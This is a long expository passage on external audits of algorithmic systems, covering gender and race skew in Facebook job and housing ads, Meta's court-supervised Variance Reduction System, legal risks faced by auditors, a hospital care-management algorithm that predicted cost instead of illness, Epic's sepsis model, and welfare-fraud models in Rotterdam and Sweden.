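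The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job to this audience, using five pictures for each. The people who saw the adverts for lumber jobs were over 90% men and over 70% white, while those who saw the adverts for janitors were over 65% women and over 75% Black. Housing adverts with identical targeting reached audiences that ranged from 51% to 72% Black.

The housing figures are better evidence about race than the job figures, because the researchers repeated the housing test with the races swapped between regions. This ruled out the possibility that the results reflected different tastes in adverts between, say, Charlotte and Raleigh. They ran the job adverts on only one arrangement, so regional tastes could also explain those results. The results for sex don't have this problem, because Facebook reported sex directly. The researchers also warned that they had measured only their own adverts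 and could not say who sees housing or job adverts in general.

### Jobs that need the same qualifications

A company could defend the lumber result by arguing that more men are qualified for the work. American employment law allows some preferences based on genuine job requirements. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed their test around this defence. They advertised pairs of real vacancies that called for similar qualifications, at employers or in trades where the actual workforce differed by sex:

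| Job | Vacancy where men predominate | Vacancy with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's, where 98% of drivers are men | Instacart, where over half are women |
| Software engineer | Nvidia, where 19% of all staff are women | Netflix, where 35% of technical staff are women |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive; women hold 17.9% of sales jobs at car dealers | Reeds Jewelers; women hold 62% of sales jobs at jewellers |

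If a platform considers only qualifications, both adverts in a pair should reach about the same share of women. The researchers ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn, with three different audiences, and tested the difference with this formula:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of women among those who saw each advert, s is the share for both adverts combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the number of times each advert was viewed. A Z above 1.96 means chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap.

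On Facebook, all nine runs showed a significant gender gap in the same direction as in the existing workforce. On LinkedIn, only one run in nine crossed the threshold, and barely. In one of the driver runs, for example, LinkedIn showed the Instacart advert 232 times to women and 194 times to men, and the Domino's advert 233 times to women and 241 times to men. The shares of women are 54.5% and 49.2%, so the formula gives a Z of about 1.6.

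The audit found no convincing bias on LinkedIn, but the evidence is weaker than for Facebook, and the audit could have missed a moderate bias. There were so few viewings that a gap would have had to reach about 6.5 percentage points to count as statistically significant. LinkedIn also withheld the location of 31% to 44% of viewings in the runs for which the researchers gave a breakdown, and they needed the location to infer viewers' sex.

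The researchers also checked whether their own instructions to Facebook had caused the gap. They had asked for people likely to apply, so they reran the pairs and asked Facebook only to reach as many people as possible. The gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three runs for each job.

This design rules out differences in qualifications as an explanation, but not differences in interest. Women might be more likely to click on the Instacart advert, in which case Facebook's prediction is accurate. Imana and colleagues argue that such a prediction may still be unlawful, because a woman who would happily deliver pizzas loses the chance to hear about the job. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether accurate predictions about a group justify treating its members differently, which an audit cannot settle.

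### The system Meta built

HUD brought its charge before Ali and colleagues published their audit, but the audit supplied the kind of evidence that Facebook had said was missing. The US Justice Department took over HUD's case, and on 21 June 2022 it sued Meta and announced a settlement. It described the lawsuit as its first to challenge algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act, stopped offering housing advertisers a tool for finding audiences similar to their existing ones, and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

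Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* how Meta tries to reduce discrimination in showing adverts. For each housing advert, Meta calculates two shares for every group, such as women.

- Eligible ratio: of all impressions of any advert that the target audience received in the past 30 days, the share that went to g.
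- Delivery ratio: of this advert's impressions, the share that went to g.

The variance is half the sum of the differences between the two:

variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio(g) − delivery ratio(g)|

Suppose the eligible ratio is 50% for each sex, but an advert goes 60% to women and 40% to men. The variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%, so Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men. It does this through the auction, where the advert with the highest total value wins:

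total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The system multiplies the bid by another number to make the advert more or less likely to win the auction. The software that determines whether to raise or lower the bid does not receive the individual user's race or sex. To measure variance by race, Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

Among housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta must keep variance by sex to no more than 10% for 91.7% of adverts, and variance by race to no more than 10% for 81%.

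### Who checks Meta's figures

The consultancy Guidehouse verifies that Meta meets the targets. It is a contracted auditor. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, although the Justice Department had to consent. The Justice Department's page on the case lists five verification reports between June 2023 and October 2024.

Every four months, Meta sends Guidehouse impression counts by group for each housing advert with at least 300 impressions. Guidehouse recalculates the variance and compares the results with the targets. Guidehouse says its review also covers how Meta samples audiences and estimates race. But according to Imana and colleagues, the firm has no privileged access to Meta's internal data, runs no test adverts and receives no information about costs. It can therefore catch a mistake in Meta's calculations more easily than one in the counts Meta supplies.

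Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of the system on real adverts. Declaring an advert to be about housing switches the system on, so they bought adverts for golf, a hair product, colleges, insurance and financial services twice, once with a false housing label and once without. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The system had little to correct by sex, because the variance was already under 5% without it for 15 of 18 adverts.

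There is good evidence that the system changes delivery, but weaker evidence that it hits the right target. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of adverts with the system on. This method assumes that the system works, so those adverts may look closer to the target than they are.

The test also showed that, with the system on, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. Nobody had asked Guidehouse to measure these effects. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, the system narrowed the gap while both groups saw less of the advert.

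The settlement allows this because it counts impressions, not people. An advert shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would score as perfectly equal. It also gives small and large adverts equal weight. Using data on 2024 political adverts, the researchers calculated that Meta could exempt the largest 19% of adverts, which made up 78.9% of all impressions, and still meet the 10% target for race. They had no evidence that Meta does this, but Guidehouse's calculation would not reveal it.

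Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, for which the settlement sets no targets. When the researchers labelled the hair advert as housing, 43% to 44% of the audience was Black. When they labelled it as a job or credit advert, the figure was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% with no label. The test used a single advert with three repetitions, but it gives some reason to doubt that the voluntary version works as well as the court-supervised one. The Justice Department had announced that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026.

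In the same study, a simpler remedy reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. The researchers split a $20 budget equally among four separate campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta bars ordinary housing advertisers from targeting by race or sex, so it would have to split the campaigns for them.

Corpus and Koenecke (2026, *Into the Unknown*) tried a version on Google with a state agency that was advertising help for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but its adverts had gone disproportionately to users Google labelled male. Splitting the budget by sex would have left out everyone whose sex Google had not guessed, so the researchers included those people in the design. This reduced the skew and cost less than stricter targeting. The adverts belonged to a working campaign, so the study is also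 evidence against the complaint that skewed delivery appears only in adverts researchers invent for a test.

### College adverts and the courts

The settlement did not cover education. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) paired adverts for three for-profit colleges, which tend to enrol more Black students, with adverts for three public colleges that were also not very selective and offered online degrees. When the adverts used neutral pictures, the for-profit college's audience had a higher share of Black users in all six runs, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The gap widened with pictures like those the colleges actually used. In a further test, the audience for DeVry University, which had faced legal scrutiny over its recruitment, was 52% Black, against 44% for Colorado State.

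The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta over college adverts in February 2025. On 24 July, the Superior Court of the District of Columbia refused to dismiss any part of the case (Washington Lawyers' Committee, *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, 2025). The court decided that the alleged conduct would be unlawful if proved, but it did not decide whether the allegations were true.

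Meta says it shows people the adverts most relevant to them. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, responds by citing a 1950 Supreme Court ruling on segregated railway dining cars, which held that low average demand among Black passengers did not excuse refusing service to one of them. Brody led the legal team that developed the lawsuit and so is not neutral, but the ruling bears directly on the question that the paired adverts left open.

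European equality bodies have already ruled against Meta. The campaign group Global Witness had placed job adverts in Britain without targeting either sex and found that 96% of the people shown a mechanic's job were men and 95% of those shown a nursery nurse's job were women. It ran similar tests in other countries. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that research sufficient for a presumption of discrimination, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*. Such a presumption leaves the company to explain the pattern, which matters a great deal to auditors with black-box access because they can show a pattern but not its cause.

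France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion that October and gave Meta three months to act, as HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* reported. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Neither body can fine the company.

### Seeing what users see

Auditing Facebook by buying adverts is slow and fairly expensive. The 2021 job audit took months of preparation and cost nearly $5,000. Auditors also learn only what happens to their own adverts. Someone who wants to know which political adverts voters saw, and why, has to collect evidence from users.

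Scraping public pages takes the least work, since one researcher can gather millions of posts. But those pages don't show what the platform put in a particular person's feed.

Simulated users avoid this problem, and the auditor can make them identical in every respect but one. A 2015 test of Google found that simulated women saw fewer adverts related to highly paid jobs than simulated men, but it could not establish whether Google or the advertisers were responsible. Simulated users also have little past activity, and most platforms forbid fake accounts.

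Donated data come from real users rather than accounts with invented histories, but people who volunteer their data may not resemble other users. Volunteers can also consent only for themselves, and a Facebook page usually contains information about other people.

### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University used donated data for the Ad Observatory, a project on political advertising. Thousands of volunteers installed its browser extension, Ad Observer, which copied the adverts they saw and Facebook's explanation of why it showed them each one. Facebook's public library of political adverts left out most of this targeting information. It also left out adverts that Facebook had failed to recognise as political, which the researchers could look for in the donated data.

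In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, Facebook demanded that the project stop. On 3 August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts. They lost access to the advert library's research interface and to CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking how posts spread.

The company said the extension scraped data without permission and collected information about people who had never installed it. It also said it had offered the researchers a dataset on how political adverts were targeted, and had acted in line with the privacy programme required by its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). This was a serious argument, because the settlement followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's app had gathered data on users' friends without asking those friends. If a platform lets one researcher collect such data, it has to explain why it refuses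 others.

The researchers answered that these other people were advertisers, who had paid to show their names to the public. They said the extension did not collect volunteers' names or their friends' posts. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and consent process before recommending it to users, and publicly disputed Facebook's account.

Two days after the accounts closed, Samuel Levine, acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook had by then conceded that the settlement did not force it to close the accounts, so its legal excuse was wrong. The privacy concern was real in general but applied poorly to this extension. None of this obliged Facebook to let the researchers back in. In the European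 Union, by contrast, some researchers now have a legal right to platform data.

### When breaking a website's rules is a crime

For years, American auditors feared being prosecuted as well as being banned from platforms. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to use a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Where courts applied those words to violations of a website's terms of service, even creating a fake account on a hiring site could be a federal crime.

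In 2016, a group of academics, including Alan Mislove, who later co-wrote the 2019 Facebook audit, challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in court. They wanted to create fake accounts to test websites for discrimination. In March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal district court in Washington, D.C., held that breaking a public website's terms does not by itself violate the act. Because the planned research was not a crime under that reading, the judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protected it. As a district court decision, the ruling does not bind other courts.

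In June 2021, the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police sergeant who was paid to search a licence-plate database. By six votes to three, the court held that people exceed authorised access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. The decision is still the leading authority on the act, but it left open whether a written rule can put part of a computer off limits or whether a technical barrier, such as a password, is required.

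In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The policy defines this as testing for security flaws, which may not cover an audit for discrimination. Another passage is more useful to such auditors, because under it, creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites against the sites' terms is not enough for a federal charge. The policy is weaker protection than a statute, since the department can change it without Congress, and it does not stop a company from suing.

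### Contract claims and the suits by X

The greater legal risk now comes from private lawsuits, especially over terms of service. In LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a firm that scraped public profiles, a federal appeals court held in 2022 that scraping public pages probably did not break the computer fraud act. But later that year a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000.

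A platform's contract may apply to scrapers only if they have logged in. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled against Meta in its suit over scraping by the firm Bright Data, because Meta's terms did not cover collecting public data while logged out. The ruling helps auditors who copy public pages but does little for those who need an account to see a personal feed or buy an advert.

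X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, has used such claims against its critics. In July 2023 it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had scraped posts for research on hateful content. X sought damages for advertising business it said it had lost because of the group's reports. Kolodny reported in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* that a federal judge in California dismissed the suit on 25 March 2024, writing that it "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech".

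The judgment protects less than that sentence suggests. X had mostly sought compensation for harm from the group's publications, and the judge would not let it recover that through a contract claim. A company that claimed only for the strain on its servers might do better. X appealed, and in November 2024 new terms took effect that set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views or collects in a day beyond the permitted limit. These damages depend on the amount of data, not the harm done by a report. Researchers have proposed safe harbours against such claims, though much of that work now concerns testers of language models.

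In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, reported that adverts from major brands had appeared next to pro-Nazi posts on X. X sued in Texas, alleging that the group had set up an account to follow extremists and large brands and had then refreshed the feed until the pairings appeared. X raises a fair question about method, since simulated browsing of this kind can show that a pairing is possible but not how often ordinary users see it. An auditor can address this by publishing the number of attempts.

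The Texas judge refused to dismiss the suit in August 2024. X had also sued in Ireland over the report, and a court in California ordered it to halt that case. An appeals court lifted the order on 19 December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long before trying to move the dispute to California (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). Media Matters therefore had to defend the same report in both the United States and Ireland.

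## Hospital and welfare algorithms: audits based on the operator's records

A hospital that uses software to score patients keeps the scores and records what happens to the patients afterwards. A welfare agency keeps a list of the people its software flagged and records what investigators found. An auditor who obtains these records can check whether the software's predictions came true.

Auditors who have the operator's records can also work without the developer's cooperation. In two American studies, researchers used hospital records to check commercial software without needing help from the company that sold it. Journalists in the Netherlands and Sweden had no cooperating operator, so they relied on laws that entitle the public to government documents.

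### Choosing patients for extra care

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs more attention from nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to pick the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools, without naming its manufacturer.

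"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" is based on a large academic hospital's records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The records contained the algorithm's scores, the insurance data used to calculate them and the quantity the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict, as well as each patient's later diagnoses, laboratory results and medical costs. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its care-management programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

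The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. If the score means the same thing for both groups, then:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Here R is the score, Y is the outcome and E is the average. This is calibration, the standard that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. The result depends on which outcome the auditor uses for Y.

An auditor who had only the insurers' payment records would have found almost nothing wrong with the algorithm, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar medical costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure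 and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

### Predicting costs instead of illness

The manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical costs in the coming year. Cost is a convenient target because insurers record it carefully and care for sicker people generally costs more. The algorithm did not use race as an input. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than care for white patients.

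Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons why Black patients receive less care: poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or get time off work, some doctors treat Black patients differently, and some Black patients distrust the health system.

An example with invented numbers shows how lower spending leads to a lower score. Anna and Beth each have four chronic conditions. Anna sees her doctors regularly, and her care costs $2,000 a year for each condition, or $8,000 in total. Beth misses appointments because she can't leave work, so her care costs $1,600 a year for each condition, or $6,400 in total. The algorithm predicts both totals correctly, but the programme only takes people with a predicted cost of at least $8,000, so Anna gets a place and Beth doesn't.

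Beth would reach $8,000 only if she developed a fifth condition (5 × $1,600). If many patients are in her position, those who do qualify will be sicker than patients like Anna who also qualify. The researchers found this pattern at the hospital's cut-off. More accurate cost predictions would not have helped Beth, because her predicted costs were already right.

### The simulated correction and the manufacturer's response

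The researchers simulated a fairer selection to measure the effect on the programme. They replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation is better as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of what a new algorithm could achieve. It used the illnesses that patients turned out to have in the year after the algorithm's input data, which no algorithm could know in advance. For a more realistic estimate, the researchers trained three algorithms of their own on the hospital's data. They changed only the target, and none of the three used race. These are the results for patients at or above the 97th percentile, in per cent:

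| Target | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0 | 14.2 | 13.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7 | 12.1 | 14.8 |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters to a health system whose main aim is to save money. But the researchers cite evidence that these programmes do not reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing medical crises.

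The hospital's doctors had some discretion over whom to enrol, and they corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had filled the same places at random among patients with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black. If it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, 26.9% would have been.

The researchers took no money from the manufacturer, signed no confidentiality agreement and did not contact it until they had finished their analysis. After they got in touch, the company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined illness with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

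The company cooperated even though the researchers had not named it, which is some evidence that developers respond to more than public embarrassment. It could also confirm the finding on its own data, which left it little room to dispute the method. But the 84% figure comes from a trial, and when the paper was published the researchers still only hoped to get the change into a later version of the product. They also warned that other developers might be less cooperative.

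### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that can detect sepsis before the staff do. Epic Systems, whose electronic records software many American hospitals use, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold that the hospital chooses. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

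In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They used records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers were independent of Epic, the model's developer, but worked for the university that operated the model, so the audit was only partly external. This made access easier, and the university had good reason to want accurate findings about software it relied on.

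Validations like this one usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

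The researchers then set the alert threshold at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospital stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that staff would have had to evaluate as many as 109 patients to find one with sepsis, depending on how they handled repeated alerts.

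Doctors often noticed sepsis without the model and gave timely treatment to 60% of the patients it missed, so the 67% miss rate overstates the danger. For the same reason, many of the model's correct alerts were of little use. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

### Epic's reply and the definition of sepsis

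Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic replied that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical" configuration. Epic said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

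A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, as Epic said, but the model would then have missed more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, because AUC takes every possible threshold into account. The 183 patients are a better argument for the model, but whether they justify alerts in 6,971 hospital stays depends on what the staff would otherwise have done with their time, which the study did not measure.

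Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Epic's definition also drew on the treatment clinicians gave, and the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor might suspect sepsis at noon and order antibiotics, and the order might raise the patient's score at 12:15. A test that dates the onset of sepsis from a later event would count the resulting alert as an early warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

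In a study of 77,000 patients, University of Michigan researchers found that the Epic sepsis model did no better than a coin toss when they used only data from before patients received tests or treatment (*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024).

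### The second version

Epic released a revised model in August 2022 and adopted Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of sepsis. The company said it had begun the work in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. That was four months before the Michigan study came out, so the study's publication can't have prompted the revision, although it may have influenced how Epic finished the work.

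The new version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare them fairly, they set each model's threshold so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Measure, lowest to highest of the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
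|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Even with version 2, most alerts were false. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, which removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases from the test.

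The 2026 figures also depend on the unit of analysis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC for version 2 of 0.86 with each patient counted once and 0.62 with each prediction evaluated separately. The first method can credit the model for a single high score at any point in a long stay. When an alert appears, a nurse has to judge whether the patient is about to become seriously ill, and the second method is closer to that question.

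Epic now cites the 2026 validation in its defence. In April 2026, Vaidya reported that an Epic spokesperson had called it independent and said the company already advises hospitals to test and adapt such models locally. But only hospitals that install the better version can benefit from it. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. We also don't know whether version 2 saves lives, because Wong and colleagues did not measure its effect on deaths.

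### Rotterdam hands over its welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for breaking benefit rules. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores. Some only had to show bank statements, but others had investigators in their homes, reportedly counting toothbrushes to see who lived there. People could lose their benefits over small errors.

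In 2023 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* published an investigation of the model based largely on the city's own files. Lighthouse Reports had sent more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to hand over a working model. The city first released the source code, a list of the inputs, its own evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. In autumn 2022, after months of negotiation, it agreed to release the trained model too.

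Rotterdam refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and instead sent charts summarising each variable. But the web file containing the charts also included the underlying rows of data, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city later confirmed that this was an accident and asked the journalists to delete the data. According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, the journalists took legal advice, restricted access and decided to keep the data until publication. The most detailed audit of a European welfare algorithm at that time therefore depended partly on data released by accident. Feathers (2023) notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities disclose much less.

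### Changing one fact about everybody

The journalists first ran the real records through the model and compared the people it scored as high-risk. This showed which groups the model flagged most often, but not why. Women might get higher scores because they are women, or because the women in the data are younger.

To separate these explanations, they made two copies of the dataset, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and left every other detail unchanged. They scored both copies and counted how many people in each scored above the cutoff for the riskiest tenth of the original data. Any difference between the copies had to come from the model's use of sex. They repeated the test for all 315 inputs and for combinations of inputs.

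| First copy of the data | Second copy | How many times as many people the model flagged in the first copy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is a woman | Everyone is a man | 1.25 |
| Everyone speaks poor Dutch | Everyone speaks good Dutch | 2.22 |
| Everyone is a migrant mother | Everyone is a single Dutch man | More than 5 |

The test also showed that the raw scores understated the effect of sex. In the original data, women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's. When the journalists changed only the sex, the difference grew to almost 0.02, so other characteristics of the women in the data had lowered their scores.

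These tests can create implausible people, such as a man over 60 with a very young child, and the model may score them oddly. The training data also differed from the welfare population as a whole. The journalists repeated the tests on artificial data and with other thresholds and got broadly similar results.

Age affected the scores more than any other input, with younger people scoring higher. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. By the city's evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding offenders than choosing people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the model's performance curve for the journalists, called the result "essentially random guessing".

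The journalists could not show that the model wrongly flagged migrants or women more often than others, because Rotterdam withheld the results of its investigations. People with poor Dutch may break the reporting rules more often, for instance because they misunderstand the forms, in which case their higher scores would be partly accurate. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people as high-risk because of their language to be indirect discrimination by origin. On that view, the finding about language matters even without outcome data.

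Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. The city's files included code for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had never been used. Rotterdam had already paused the model in 2021, so the investigation did not cause the pause. According to the *WIRED* article as republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed auditors had found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of the data risked producing biased results. In 2023 the city was redesigning the system and declined to share details of the new model.

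### Sweden refuses, and another agency answers

Sweden has one of the world's oldest freedom of information laws, but its Social Insurance Agency was far less open than Rotterdam. In October 2021 Lighthouse Reports asked about the agency's use of algorithms to select benefit applicants for investigation. The agency refused that request and many more over the next three years, on the grounds that fraudsters could use the answers to avoid detection. As a test, the journalists asked for figures the agency had already published in its annual reports, and according to Lighthouse Reports, it refused to provide those too.

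The journalists asked ISF, the agency's independent supervisor, for the data behind an earlier report, and ISF released the same dataset that the agency had refused to disclose. For that report, ISF had examined a model in 2018 that selected parents who claimed an allowance for staying at home with a sick child. ISF had concluded that the model failed to treat people equally, and the agency had rejected its analysis.

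The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had picked 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. For each person, the records showed whether investigators had found a mistake in the application.

The random cases are valuable because they show how often ordinary applicants make mistakes. An auditor needs that information to calculate how often a model wrongly flags people in a given group:

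false positive rate = people flagged who had made no mistake ÷ all applicants who had made no mistake

The second number includes many people whom nobody investigated. Lighthouse Reports and its partner, the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*, used the random cases to estimate that number among the 977,730 people who applied that year.

| Groups compared | How many times as likely the model was to select the first group | How many times as likely it was to wrongly flag people in the first group who had made no mistake |
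|---|---|---|
| Women and men | More than 1.5 | More than 1.7 |
| People of foreign and of Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 |
| People without and with a university degree | More than 3.3 | More than 3 |
| People with below-median and above-median incomes | Nearly 3 | More than 3 |

The evidence of unfairness is strongest for women. The random cases showed no sign that women make more mistakes than men, and the model's flags were slightly less likely to be correct for women. For people of foreign background, the measures conflict. The model wrongly flagged more of them than of people of Swedish background, but its flags on them were 1.2 times as likely to be correct. Each side could therefore cite a measure that supported its position, as in the COMPAS dispute.

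The agency had designed its own fairness test after ISF's criticism. When the journalists ran the 2017 data through it, the model passed. The test's first step was so lenient that the model could have selected nearly four times as many women as men without failing. The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis, but it argued that being selected is not a disadvantage because a human investigator makes the final decision. However, an investigation can burden someone who has done nothing wrong, and in the American hospital, human judgement had removed only a small part of the algorithm's bias.

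### How the Swedish model came to an end

After the investigation appeared in November 2024, Amnesty International called on the agency to stop using the system. In June 2025 Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry and cited the article in its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*. The agency replied on 5 September that it had taken the model out of use just over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back.

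IMY closed the case that November without deciding whether the agency had broken the law, because the practice IMY had meant to examine had ended (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). The inquiry therefore produced no ruling that parents wrongly flagged by the model could use.

The agency gave a different reason. It told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*) that it had stopped using the model so that it could assess whether the model complied with the European Union's new AI Act. It added that it now received absence data from employers, which it expected to be fairly accurate. The timing still suggests that the inquiry played a part, and the inquiry arose at least partly from the journalists' work. ISF had reached a similar conclusion about the model in 2018 with the same data, but the agency kept using it for another seven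 years.

### What privacy rules keep from auditors

Rotterdam gave the journalists its model but no outcome data, so they could show what raised a person's score but not whether the high scores were mistaken. In Sweden, they had outcome data from ISF but no access to the model. They could show whom it wrongly flagged but not which inputs were responsible. Obermeyer and colleagues could both measure the bias and explain it because the hospital's records covered the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, along with the patients' health.

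Privacy law prevented even the hospital study's researchers from publishing patients' records, so they released their code with an artificial dataset that resembles the real one. Other people can use it to check the calculations but cannot confirm the result on real patients, which makes the manufacturer's replication more important.

In Sweden, ISF split its dataset into five versions, one each for sex, country of birth, foreign background, income and education. This made individuals harder to identify but prevented the journalists from checking combinations of these traits, such as women of foreign background. *Gender Shades* had found its highest error rates in a combination of this kind.

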